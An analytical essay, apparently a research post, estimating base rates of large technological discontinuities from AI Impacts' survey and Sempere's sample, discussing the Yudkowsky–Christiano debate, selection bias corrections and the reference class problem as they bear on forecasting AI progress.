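The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957. Grace reports that early intercontinental missiles travelled at about 11,000 miles an hour and cut the shortest time to get a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Even the slowest missile able to cross the ocean would have been hundreds of years ahead of the aeroplane trend. Aeroplanes could in principle have reached such speeds first, which would have prevented a jump, but rockets were improving so much faster that they were bound to be far ahead by the time they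 had the range to compete.

Grace notes that someone could plausibly have predicted this jump. The German V-2 missile of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles, which implies a speed of about 2,800 miles an hour by the simplified formula. Rockets were therefore already much faster than aeroplanes 13 years before a rocket could cross the Atlantic. The main thing left to forecast was when their range would double three more times.

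Whether the missile belongs in a base rate of surprises therefore depends on which technologies the imagined forecaster was following. Someone who extrapolated only the Atlantic record would have been wrong by centuries, while someone who also followed rockets might have been wrong by a few years. AI Impacts' count measures the first kind of error, so it's a fair guide for a forecaster who has one trendline and knows of no rival technologies. It probably overstates how often a well-informed forecaster would be badly surprised.

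### Finding a precursor afterwards

It's suspiciously easy to explain a jump by pointing to a hidden trend once we know which technology won. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that people can always find some continuous precursor in hindsight. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Almost every invention has precursors that contain most of its parts.
2. A small change in design can make an enormous difference to what a technology does.
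3. After the event, people can search all the precursors, and all the ways of measuring them, for a series that leads smoothly to the invention.
4. They will nearly always find one, even if the invention surprised everybody at the time.
5. Finding one is therefore little evidence that the invention was predictable, or that its precursors had effects in proportion to their similarity.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky's example for the second is the nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons to about one 22,000th of what it was, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. An hour before the first working reactor, there was one with a factor just below 1, but it was of very little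 use as a source of power.

The Wright brothers are a similar case. Yudkowsky pointed out that the prototypes they built before the Flyer weren't powered aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Astral Codex Ten also quotes him as saying that no earlier cryptocurrency used 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10 percent of its transactions. This example is weaker, since nobody can measure what percentage of Bitcoin's ideas an earlier cryptocurrency used. But the second premise requires only some clear cases, such as the reactor.

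The third and fourth premises are also largely right, although explosives are a partial exception. Nobody has found a smooth series in energy per kilogram that leads from TNT to the first nuclear bomb. Christiano's best case for continuity in nuclear weapons was that, after a few more years and tens of billions more in spending, they would have become a significant but not overwhelming improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. That may well be true, but value per dollar is the kind of measure people turn to after the more obvious one has jumped.

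The conclusion follows for a series that someone finds afterwards, but not for one that people were already following. The first reactor also illustrates this. As Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942, they measured how close it was to the threshold after adding each layer and predicted which layer would take it across, so they knew roughly when the output would change abruptly.

Christiano also denied that the smooth cases were hand-picked. He said that he and others had looked at all the examples they could find, and that almost none resembled the AI transition Yudkowsky expected. He added that anyone who thinks smooth trends mean little ought to be surprised by every uneventful year in batteries, solar panels and microscopes. This is a good argument against expecting jumps everywhere, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's actual position, which is that general AI will be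 unlike most technologies. Yudkowsky also said that he didn't rely much on base rates.

The two men also preferred different lineages for AI itself. Astral Codex Ten calls their exchange "reference class tennis", a term for trading analogies until one of them gives the desired answer. Yudkowsky's favourites included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors. Christiano's included the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships. (Ships are an odd choice for his side, given the *Great Eastern*.)

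The choice has large consequences. The step from our ape ancestors to humans took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, or 1.4 percent. In a history of AI that began in 1955, the same share would be about a year. Astral Codex Ten, which makes this calculation, calls the comparison very forced. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful.

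### Where a field begins and ends

Christiano expects smoother progress in crowded fields, where people find the easy improvements quickly. A commenter on the debate objected that how crowded a field is depends on where someone draws its boundary. The Wright brothers' field was uncrowded if it was only heavier-than-air flight, but more crowded if it included balloons and airships.

The commenter imagined someone defending the theory after a small team had suddenly built transformative AI. The defender could say that AI was a crowded field, but that the team had used "Technology X", which hardly anyone else was working on. Unless someone fixes the boundary of the field beforehand, no jump could count against the theory.

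DeepMind's Go programs are a real example of this problem. Christiano explained DeepMind's lead by noting that few people were working on Go in 2015, although many were working on AI. His best guess was that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs, just enough for a discontinuity. The jump came from an uncrowded field, as he would expect, if the relevant field is Go programs, but from a crowded one if it is AI.

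Christiano's main reply was that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field nobody may notice it until it takes the lead, but in a large one people invest in it well before then. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. So a forecaster can plot two continuous curves and estimate when they will cross, without deciding whether they belong to one field or two.

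Christiano's reply is a strong answer to the claim that jumps in important fields will come without warning, but it doesn't rule out discontinuities in the record. Aeroplanes were publicly known for 16 years before they beat the liners, and the Atlantic record still jumped. His reply implies only that someone watching the right rival technology would have warning. He also allowed for exceptions. Some technologies may have such high fixed costs that even the first version is far better than anything before it, and a private project may work for years before announcing a result, so that outsiders see a jump where insiders saw steady progress.

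The first commenter had also asked how Christiano's theory could explain small companies that succeed where large ones fail. Another commenter answered that one has to count the failed startups too. If startups as a whole earned 100 percent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, something would be wrong with the theory, but if they earned only 10 percent, the successes would look like an ordinary reward for taking risks.

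The first commenter replied that progress can be smooth on average without being smooth in fact, which seems right. Suppose a thousand startups each have a one in a thousand chance of transforming an industry. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. We need to count failures to estimate whether a particular attempt will cause a jump, but to forecast the whole field, we also need to know how many people are trying. Christiano's further answer was that surprise successes by startups account for a very small share of technological progress, however one measures it. If so, jumps may occur fairly often in narrow fields but rarely have much effect on a broad one.

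By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was smaller than it had first seemed. The commenter thought that a fundamentally new idea usually changes the pace of progress rather than causing an immediate leap, because the first version is only slightly better than what it replaces. Christiano thought the first version was usually worse. On either view, the record would show a change in slope. Christiano thought AI might well look fairly different within 20 years but probably not within five. The commenter thought a new approach was unlikely in any given year but would be unsurprising within a decade. They still differed on whether such a change would come with useful warning.

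A new idea may not change the trend. Another participant cited the chip designer Jim Keller, who describes Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of separate curves. Each technique for shrinking transistors reaches its limit, and engineers replace it with another. Progress looks smooth in a lineage that covers all the techniques, but slows and stops in one that follows a single technique.

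### Horses and cars

The commenters' longest argument was about horses. Gwern noted that breeders had increased horses' speed by easily a quarter since the mid-1800s. Someone who forecast the future of transport or warfare from this steady trend would have missed cars and aircraft. Christiano agreed that a faster-improving technology often overtakes a slower-improving one, but said that cars replaced horses slowly, after many bad cars and a long period in which anyone could watch cars improve.

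A third participant thought that the bad cars supported the opposite conclusion. They had existed for years with almost no effect, until they became good enough to take over. Because few people had invested in them, they also had a lot of room to improve quickly once money moved from horses to cars. An investor who relied on how rarely new technologies displace old ones would have felt safe throughout.

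The speed figures support Christiano's view. The first recognised land speed record for a car, set in 1898, was 39 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a racehorse, and a car passed 60 the next year. Cars could use the same roads as horses and didn't have to meet a threshold like the width of an ocean, so the speed record for road travel mostly began to rise faster at that point instead of jumping. The number of horses in the United States didn't peak until well into the 1910s, so an investor who watched cars had more than ten years' warning of the decline.

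But the investor had to be watching cars, because neither the horse trend nor the general rate at which new technologies succeed gave any sign that change was coming. A forecaster who follows only the leading technology can be badly wrong even if every technology improves smoothly.

### Lineages drawn by rule

Researchers have tried to replace these judgements with rules. A rule is useful for a base rate only if someone could have applied it before knowing which technology would succeed. Otherwise, the outcome affects which cases look continuous.

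In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis criticised earlier work for using circular definitions. If a technology counts as radical because it displaced its rivals, nobody can test whether radical technologies displace their rivals. They divided technologies by scientific principle instead. Inkjet and laser printers are different technologies under this rule, because one sprays ink and the other uses light and electric charge to place toner. A new part or layout that relies on the same principle counts as part of the existing technology.

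Sood and Tellis applied the rule to 14 technologies in four markets, including desktop printers and display monitors. They found long periods without improvement followed by sharp gains, rather than the S-shaped curve of the usual theory. Rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, whereas the theory held that a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it.

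This is a problem for anyone who hopes that narrow lineages are smooth, as Dosi's account suggests. It also complicates Christiano's advice to plot two curves and see where they cross, because a rival that improves in steps gives less warning. The steps needn't be discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense, however, since a large gain after a long pause may score little or nothing on its measure.

People could have applied most of this rule in advance, since a printer's operating principle is known when it goes on sale. It is less clear that they could have chosen the markets in advance, because a researcher has to decide which products compete and which measure of performance matters, and both are easier to see afterwards. Technologies that never reached the market are also missing.

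Patent citations offer a more mechanical method. Inventors and patent examiners cite earlier patents, so the citations form a network going back in time. *Mapping technological trajectories as patent citation networks* (Verspagen, 2007) uses such a network to trace the history of fuel cells. The method counts how many chains of citations pass through each link, then follows the busiest links from early patents to late ones. This route represents the main line of development, which is roughly what Dosi means by a trajectory.

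A researcher could run this method on all the patents granted up to 1990, for example, and get a result that uses no later knowledge. The method has a strong hindsight bias when run on today's patents, because whether a patent lies on a busy route depends partly on whether later inventors built on it. An approach that failed will usually look like a side branch, even if it was the leading candidate at the time.

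Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, proposed an index that scores an invention by how later patents cite it. If they cite the invention without the earlier work it built on, its score is close to 1, which suggests that it replaced that work. If they cite both, its score is close to −1. The index may be a good way to find past breaks between lineages, but it can't classify an invention on the day it appears, because no later patents have cited it yet.

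The patent domains of Singh and colleagues come closer to a rule that could be used in advance, because they rely on the classes the patent office assigns to each invention. The office revises its classes and reclassifies old patents, so a researcher would need the version in force at the time. Patents also show which technologies share knowledge but not which ones compete, which is a more serious limitation. Ships' engines and aeroplanes would fall into different domains, and the citations between them would not show that ships and aeroplanes might carry the same passengers.

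An apparent physical limit can also be a poor place to end one technology's lineage and start another, because the limit may apply only to some companies' designs. Clayton Christensen (1992), in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, found this in the disk drive industry. Some companies decided that an established type of recording head had little improvement left and moved to a newer type, while others went on improving the old one well past that point.

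Rebecca Henderson (1995) found much the same in *Of life cycles real and imaginary*, a study of optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips. Experts repeatedly predicted that the technology was near its limit, but it outlasted their predictions. They had underestimated how much lenses, other components and the needs of chip makers would change. A forecaster who started a new lineage at each predicted limit would have done so too early several times.

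All of these rules require judgement, but a forecaster can make that judgement before the outcome is known. The forecaster should start with the wide lineage, defined by purpose, because it includes rivals that work on different principles. The forecaster can then plot each rival separately, including those that can't yet compete, and note why they can't. For Atlantic crossings in 1910, the rivals would have included liners, which travelled at about 30 miles an hour, and aeroplanes, which were already twice as fast but could fly only a few hundred miles.

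## Turning a few historical jumps into a probability

After choosing a metric, a curve and a lineage, a forecaster still has to turn a count of past jumps into a probability for a new trend. Starting from the survey's 12 trends in 38, the forecaster can get a 25 percent chance of a large robust discontinuity in the next decade or a 0.03 percent chance, depending on what they divide the jumps by. Neither figure corrects for how AI Impacts searched for its cases.

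### The interval around 32 percent

Even a random sample of 38 trends could contain too many or too few jumps by luck. A common way to allow for this is to start with a weak assumption about the true share, called a prior, and let the data revise it. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who knows very little beforehand. It has the same effect as adding half a trend with a jump and half a trend without one to the data:

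estimate = (12 + ½) ÷ (38 + 1) ≈ 32 percent

The 95 percent interval runs from about 19 to 47 percent. If the 38 trends were a random sample and independent of each other, the true share would have a 95 percent chance of lying in that range.

Another weak prior would hardly change the estimate. For example, adding one whole trend to the group that jumped and one to the group that didn't gives 13 in 40, or 32.5 percent. A strong prior would change it more. Someone who expected one trend in twenty to jump, and was as sure of this as if they had already examined 20 trends, would estimate 13 in 58, or 22 percent.

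The interval is too narrow because several of the survey's trends include the same buildings and ocean crossings. If the 38 trends carry only as much information as 19 independent ones, the data amount to about 6 jumps in 19, and the interval widens to 14–54 percent.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias in how the researchers chose which trends to examine. If AI Impacts had used the same methods to examine 3,800 trends and found jumps in 1,200, the interval would shrink to between 30 and 33 percent, but the sample would be just as skewed towards jumps.

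### Correcting for selection

If we knew the selection ratio, we could remove the bias with simple arithmetic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trends have a jump, and a researcher looking for jumps examines 10 percent of those trends and 2 percent of the rest, so the selection ratio is 5. The sample contains 10 trends with a jump and 18 without, and jumps seem to occur in 36 percent of trends when the true figure is 10 percent.

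The correction works on odds, which are the number of trends with a jump divided by the number without:

true odds = observed odds ÷ selection ratio

In the example, the observed odds are 10 to 18. Dividing them by 5 gives 2 to 18, or a probability of 10 percent, which is the true value. The table shows the survey's observed odds of 12 to 26 after correction for various ratios. The intervals are Jeffreys intervals with the same correction applied to each end.

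| Selection ratio | True share of trends | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 32% | 19–47% |
| 2 | 19% | 10–31% |
| 5 | 8% | 4–15% |
| 10 | 4% | 2–8% |
| 20 | 2% | 1–4% |

Sampling error makes the odds uncertain by a factor of about four across the interval, while not knowing whether the ratio is 1 or 20 makes them uncertain by a factor of 20. A better estimate of the ratio would therefore help more than a few dozen more trends found in the same way.

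Jumps that the researchers missed call for a separate upward correction. If 15 of the 38 trends had a large robust discontinuity and the survey detected only 12, a selection ratio of 5 gives a true share of 12 percent instead of 8.

A forecaster who is unsure of the ratio should average the resulting probabilities, not the ratios. If ratios of 1, 5 and 20 seem equally likely, the corresponding probabilities are 32, 8 and 2 percent, which average 14 percent. Putting the average ratio of about 8.7 into the formula would give only 5 percent, because this method gives too little weight to the possibility that the sample was hardly biased.

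### What could estimate the selection ratio

One way to estimate the ratio is to compare the survey with a sample that wasn't chosen for its jumps. Sempere's figure of 4 technologies in 50 gives odds of 4 to 46, and the survey's odds are about 5.3 times higher. Chance variation in the smaller sample alone would allow a ratio anywhere from about 2 to 17. The comparison is also partly circular, because Sempere reached 4 by assuming that a third of his 12 big discontinuities would hold up, and a third is close to the survey's rate.

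The eight technologies that appear in both studies give a more direct estimate. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere rated as big discontinuities, but only one of the other 38. It was therefore about 22 times as likely to have investigated a technology if he rated it as a big discontinuity.

This is too high, because the correction should use the ratio for technologies that really jumped, not for those that only looked as if they had. Three of the eight had a large robust discontinuity. If four of all 50 did, AI Impacts investigated three of those four and five of the other 46, which makes the ratio about 7. If the true number is six, the ratio is a little over 4, and if it is ten, about 2.4. A ratio of around 5 is therefore reasonable, but it rests on three confirmed cases and a guess about the technologies that nobody checked.

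A better estimate of the overall ratio would multiply the ratios for each stage of selection. Somebody has to notice a technology and suggest it, and the researchers then have to take it up, find data and choose a metric. If jumps make a trend three times as likely to pass the first stage and 1.5 times as likely to pass the rest combined, the overall ratio is 4.5.

The fifty or so suggestions that AI Impacts had not finished investigating could help measure the bias from the later stages. A researcher could pick ten at random and examine them as thoroughly as the published cases. If they jumped about as often, as Grace guessed they would, the later stages probably added little bias. Researchers can't use these suggestions to measure bias from the first stage, because somebody had already thought each of them worth submitting. To measure that bias, they could collect the histories of a random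 list of metrics, ask a new group of people to suggest discontinuities, and see how much more often the suggestions matched metrics that had jumped than those that hadn't.

### Years, records and progress

Forecasting the next ten years requires a rate of jumps instead of a share of trends, and a forecaster can calculate that rate by dividing the survey's number of jumps by any of several denominators.

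| Unit of exposure | Rate of large robust discontinuities | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| Years, averaged across trends | 0.1% a year | 1% in a decade |
| Years, pooled | About 0.003% a year | 0.03% in a decade |
| New records | 1.4% per record | 25% in a decade with 20 records |
| Progress | 14% of all progress | 14% that a given level arrives in a jump |

AI Impacts gives the pooled rate as around 0.02 percent a year, which appears to count all 88 discontinuities rather than only the 14 large robust ones. At that rate, 88 discontinuities would take 440,000 years and 14 would take 70,000. The survey's altitude data alone go back some 350,000 years, so only the count of 88 fits. Counting just the 14 lowers the rate to about 0.003 percent a year.

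The two yearly rates differ because they weight the trends differently. Suppose one trend had one jump in 50 years and another had none in 10,000. Their yearly rates are 2 percent and zero, which average 1 percent. Pooling the years gives one jump in 10,050 years, or about 0.01 percent a year.

For a modern metric, the average across trends is better than the pooled rate, since most of the pooled years are from the Stone Age. But short trends strongly influence the average. Superconductors had one large robust jump in roughly a century. If about 30 trends went into the average, that jump accounts for around a third of the 0.1 percent average.

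Applying a yearly rate to a new trend also assumes that each year offers about as many opportunities for a jump as a year of the old trends did. This is reasonable for bridges if engineers build long ones about as often as they used to, but doubtful for AI, because many more people work on AI each year than ever tried to build the world's tallest pyramid.

Counting new records allows for this difference in activity. With a 1.4 percent chance per record, the chance of at least one jump in 20 records is:

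1 − (1 − 0.014)^20 ≈ 25 percent

This unit is defensible when each record is a separate attempt of roughly the same kind as those in the survey. It is unreliable when developers can choose how many records to divide their progress into. If AI companies split the same decade of improvement into 200 small releases, each a new record, the formula would give a 94 percent chance of a jump, even though the technology would be the same. A forecaster could reduce this problem by counting only new model generations. Five in a decade would give about 7 percent.

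If a metric is certain to reach some important level eventually, a forecaster can use the rate per unit of progress to estimate how likely it is to get there in a jump, whenever that happens. Grace puts the chance of a given level of progress arriving in a large robust discontinuity at around 14 percent, much higher than the yearly rate. The two rates are compatible because jumps can be rare and still account for a lot of the total progress.

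The 14 percent depends on where the data stop, though. The explosives series ends with early nuclear weapons, so the 1945 jump makes up over 99 percent of the progress in it. The best hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times as powerful for their weight as those early weapons. If the series included them, the 1945 jump would make up only about 0.1 percent of the total. On a logarithmic scale, its share would fall less, from around 85 percent to a little under half. This makes the logarithmic version of the survey's figure, 16 percent, somewhat more trustworthy for technologies that grow exponentially.

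Forecasters can also count the inputs to a technology instead of years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI risk, considers researcher-years and computing power as inputs in a report on when artificial general intelligence might arrive. If research effort doubles every ten years, the coming decade will contain about as much of it as all previous decades together. A field that had one jump in its first 70 years would then have about a 63 percent chance of another in the next decade, compared with 13 percent if the forecaster counted years. Effort seems the most natural unit for a fast-growing field, provided that more effort brings more chances of a jump instead of smoother progress. But AI Impacts gives no rate per researcher-year, and nobody has good figures for the effort behind most of the survey's trends.

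The definition of a large discontinuity creates a problem that no change of unit fixes. On a metric that doubles every year, a hundred-year jump means a rise of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion times. The leap from the best earlier explosive to nuclear weapons was about eleven doublings. A leap of that size would put such a metric only about ten years ahead. The survey's rates for century-sized jumps therefore probably overstate the chance of one in a fast-moving field, though a jump of fewer years could still be an enormous change.

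All the rates in the table also need correcting for selection. For new records, AI Impacts reports a rate of 4.9 percent in the trends that had at least one large robust discontinuity. Twenty records at that rate give a 63 percent chance of a jump. If only trends of this type can jump, and they make up 8 percent of all trends (a selection ratio of 5), the chance for a trend of unknown type is 8 percent of 63 percent, or about 5 percent. This estimate is very rough, since the researchers identified such trends by their jumps, but it shows that selection could account for most of the 25 percent.

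### Sempere's yearly rates

Sempere derived yearly rates from his Wikipedia sample by measuring how long technologies took to have their first big discontinuity. The wait averaged 1,055 years from the first mention of each technology, which implies a rate of roughly 0.1 percent a year. He called this very similar to AI Impacts' figure. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because his average includes only technologies that jumped and counts all their big discontinuities, while AI Impacts' average includes trends that never jumped and counts only large robust discontinuities.

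He considered 1,055 years too long in any case. Printing, aluminium and aviation go back thousands of years, and in his sample the first big discontinuity after printing in 1450 was the petroleum industry in 1850. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The other 11 waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which gave a rate that he rounded to 1 percent a year.

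The tenfold increase comes largely from moving the start date. The five longest waits, of 100 years or more, are all for technologies older than 1750, such as petroleum and aviation. Counting from 1800 instead of 1750 would shorten each of these waits by 50 years, reduce the average wait to 65 years and raise the rate to 1.5 percent.

The average also leaves out technologies that have not yet had a jump. Statisticians call such cases censored, and usually include them by dividing the number of jumps by the total years without one across all technologies. *Added techprior database* (Sempere 2020) gives the start dates needed to do this for nearly all 50 technologies. Counting from 1750 or their own beginnings to 2020, the 38 without a big discontinuity went a combined 8,600 years or so without a jump. The 11 that jumped add 969 years before their jumps, so the rate is 11 jumps in about 9,500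 years, or 0.12 percent a year.

The rate would fall to about 0.01 percent without the 1750 cut-off and with printing included. Ceramics and furniture alone would then contribute about 63,000 years, much as the altitude record does in the survey.

Sempere allowed for technologies that never jump by taking a roughly 10 percent chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity and multiplying it by 1 percent a year, which gave 0.1 percent a year. If we count all the waiting years and keep his assumption that a third of big discontinuities are large and robust, the rate is only 0.04 percent a year. His rate is higher because it spreads the chance of a jump over 88 years, but the technologies in his sample had been waiting more than 190 years on average.

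He was cautious about turning waiting times into a yearly probability at all. He suggested that a technology might need a minimum time after its invention before it can jump, or that the chance of a jump might differ between the inventor's generation and later ones. It is hardly possible to test either idea with 11 cases.

### Sempere's adjustment for AI

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust discontinuity from about 10 percent to about 30 percent. He also doubled the yearly rate, to perhaps 2 percent, assuming AI will have one. Together, these changes raise the chance of such a discontinuity within a decade from about 1 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

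He said he made the adjustment because he had more information and his own views about AI, "perhaps because GPT-3 was maybe a discontinuity for language models". He said it drew on his experience as a forecaster rather than a principled method, and that more thought might change it substantially. He added that the probabilities might apply only while humans are doing the research.

Going from a 10 percent to a 30 percent chance raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a nearly fourfold increase. To justify that, the evidence about AI would have to be nearly four times as likely if AI is going to have a large robust discontinuity as if it isn't.

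GPT-3 is not such strong evidence by itself, because it was close to the trend in perplexity. A commenter also argued that even a sudden, huge increase in spending would not produce a large jump. At the time, the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The commenter estimated that a secret trillion-dollar project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power, which was growing extremely fast. This argument covers only jumps in spending, so a new idea could still have produced a larger jump. The survey's two AI trends were both smooth, which is also weak evidence against large jumps.

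The 30 percent estimate mostly reflects Sempere's opinion of AI, and a reader who doesn't share that opinion has no reason to move from 10 percent to 30. The estimate could still be reasonable as a personal judgement.

### Letting different kinds of technology have different rates

A single base rate treats all metrics alike until the forecaster learns something about them. The survey's results make this hard to accept. If its 88 discontinuities had fallen at random on 38 identical trends, only about four trends would have had none, but 18 had none. The varying lengths of the trends and near-duplicates must explain some of the difference, but the difference is too large to ignore.

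The 14 large robust discontinuities show no such clustering. Scattering them at random would leave about 26 trends without one, which is the actual number. This is only weak evidence that all trends are equally likely to have one, because 14 cases are few and Grace's robustness test makes it hard for a second jump to count soon after a first.

The forecaster could calculate a separate rate for each kind of metric, but some kinds have so few trends that the results would be silly. None of the survey's six product performance trends had a large discontinuity, and nobody should conclude that one is impossible. A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate rates and a single rate. It assumes that each kind has its own rate and that these rates vary around a shared average. A kind with many trends then gets an estimate close to its own record, and a kind with few gets one closer to the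 average. In a simple version:

estimate = (jumps in this kind + *w* × shared average) ÷ (trends of this kind + *w*)

The weight *w* is the number of trends that the shared average counts as. It should be smaller the more the kinds differ. The table applies the formula to the survey's large discontinuities, robust or not, for which the shared average is 39 percent.

| Kind of metric | Trends with a large discontinuity | Own rate | Estimate with *w* = 2 | Estimate with *w* = 20 |
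|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 11 of 16 | 69% | 65% | 52% |
| Technical features | 3 of 8 | 38% | 38% | 39% |
| Product performance | 0 of 6 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| All others | 1 of 8 | 13% | 18% | 32% |

The spread of the four rates suggests a weight of about 2, but four kinds are far too few to be confident of this. The choice of weight matters most where data are scarce. If a forecaster treated AI as a separate kind, with no large discontinuity in two trends, the estimate would be 20 percent with a weight of 2 and 36 percent with a weight of 20. Both estimates are too high to the extent that the survey was more likely to include trends with jumps.

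A proper model would need several trends of each kind, chosen without regard to whether they contain jumps, and the kinds would have to be defined before anyone looked at the results. It would also need to account for the length of each trend and group near-duplicates, such as the four height records. If the true rate for a kind were about 8 percent, measuring it to within 8 percentage points either way would take around 45 independent trends. Four kinds would need about 180, nearly five times as many as the survey has.

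The patent domains of Singh and colleagues are a possible source. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a blog post about their study, suggests testing the predicted rates of improvement by choosing a random sample of domains and examining the productivity of each in detail. The same data could be used to count jumps. The post also notes that the ten domains with the fastest predicted improvement all seem fairly closely related. A hierarchical model would have to group such domains, because ten related computing domains are much less informative than ten unrelated ones.

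Small jumps could also provide evidence about large ones. Grace asks whether the steps in a trend follow a recognisable distribution, since this could help to estimate the chance of rare large steps. The survey found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of at least a hundred and 17 of at least a thousand, so each tenfold increase in size leaves about 44 percent of them. If this pattern held generally, a researcher could estimate the number of hundred-year jumps in a field by counting its ten-year jumps.

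The historical base rate probably doesn't hold for AI. Eleven of the 17 largest discontinuities date from before 1800, when progress was slow. A field where performance doubles every year or two can't produce many jumps equal to a thousand years of progress at the previous rate.

### The probabilities and their assumptions

In the table, a jump means a large robust discontinuity. Of the figures based on the survey, only those in rows that mention a selection ratio are corrected for the survey's search for jumps.

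| Chance of | Probability | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A jump somewhere in a trend's recorded history | 32% (19–47%) | The 38 trends are a random sample of independent trends |
| The same | 32% (14–54%) | The sample is random, but overlap makes it worth only 19 trends |
| The same | 19% | Selection ratio of 2 |
| The same | 8% | Selection ratio of 5 |
| The same | 2% | Selection ratio of 20 |
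| A jump at some point in a technology's history | 8% | A third of the 12 big discontinuities in the Wikipedia sample are large and robust, and the other 38 technologies have none |
| A jump at some point in AI | 30% | Sempere's judgement about AI is right |
| A jump in a decade | 0.03% | Every year in the survey's data counts equally, back to the Stone Age |
| The same | 0.4% | Wikipedia technologies since 1750 are representative, and a third of their big discontinuities are large and robust |
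| The same | 1% | The average yearly rate across the survey's trends applies |
| The same | 25% | The decade brings 20 records, each with the survey's average chance of a jump |
| The same | 5% | The decade brings 20 records, only some trends can jump, and the selection ratio is 5 |
| A jump in AI in a decade | 5–6% | Sempere's 30% is right, with a rate of 2% a year if AI is going to jump |
| A given level of progress arriving in a jump | 14% | Jumps make up the same share of future progress as they did in the survey |

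## Whether the result is a meaningful prior

The estimated chance of a large robust discontinuity in the next decade ranges from 0.03 percent, if every year since the Stone Age counts equally, to 25 percent, if the decade brings 20 new records. More data would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't settle which past cases a new trend should be compared with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they disagree about whether it has a solution.

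### One case in many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Everything has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both could be true, and a doctor couldn't tell from these figures whether to send an English patient with tuberculosis there.

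Someone forecasting AI with the survey's data is in the doctor's position. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. Of the survey's 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, 14 (93 percent) had a discontinuity. But the loss is also an AI trend, and neither of the survey's two AI trends had one.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed the best-known rule for choosing a reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Under this rule, Venn's doctor should look for records of English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. If there are none, the rule can't settle which of the two original classes to use, because neither contains the other. Someone also has to decide when a class is too small to be reliable.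 Two AI trends are clearly too few, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the survey's eight technical features are enough.

### Hájek's argument

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects versions of every main interpretation of probability, not just those that define probability as frequency. The table applies his argument to a technological jump.

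| Interpretation | What a probability is | Where the choice of class comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | How often something happens in a class | Which past trends to count |
| Classical | The share of equally possible cases | "Jump or no jump" gives one half, while "none, moderate or large" gives a large jump one third |
| Logical | How strongly the evidence supports a claim | Which evidence to include, and in what terms to describe it |
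| Propensity | The tendency of a set-up to produce a result | Whether the set-up is "a well-funded laboratory" or "a well-funded laboratory with a new idea" |
| Subjective | A person's degree of belief | Which frequencies the person's beliefs ought to follow |

The subjectivist in the last row can avoid choosing a reference class by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. But then a forecaster who says 50 percent is no more mistaken than one who says 1 percent. Hájek calls accounts of this sort "no-theory" theories, because they don't explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. A subjectivist who adds a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies must again choose which frequencies to use.

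Hájek treats every probability as conditional. The probability of a jump given that something is a technology and the probability given that it is an AI trend are different quantities, so they don't conflict. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that the practical problem of which one to act on remains, since the doctor still has to decide whether to send John Smith to Madeira.

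### Three replies

Jonathan Fuller, who writes on the philosophy of medicine, proposed treating a probability as a degree of belief about an individual patient, which he thought would avoid the difficulty. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies that Fuller misidentifies the problem, because the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should shape the belief. Calling the probability a degree of belief doesn't help with that. This reply seems right, and it applies equally to a forecaster who calls 5 percent a personal judgement.

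The legal scholar Edward Cheng gave a more practical answer in 2009, arguing that choosing a reference class is like choosing a statistical model. A narrower class fits past data better but is more likely to fit chance patterns in them too. The Akaike information criterion is one way to score this trade-off. It favors giving a group its own rate only if doing so raises the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data) by more than 1.

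The survey has just enough data to try this. Large discontinuities, robust or not, occurred in 11 of 16 product features and 4 of the other 22 trends. Using separate rates for these two groups raises the log-likelihood by about 5.1, which easily justifies the split. Separating the two AI trends from the other 20 adds only about 0.4, too little to justify a third group. Someone who applied Cheng's approach to these three groups would therefore forecast AI from all 22 trends that aren't product features, which gives 18 percent instead of the 39 percent for all 38 trends.

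This criterion is better than arguing about analogies, but it still requires judgement, because it can only compare the classes that someone proposes. Grace defined the types of metric, and she reported the split between product features and the rest because the difference was striking. The criterion also can't correct for the bias from surveying technologies by searching for jumps.

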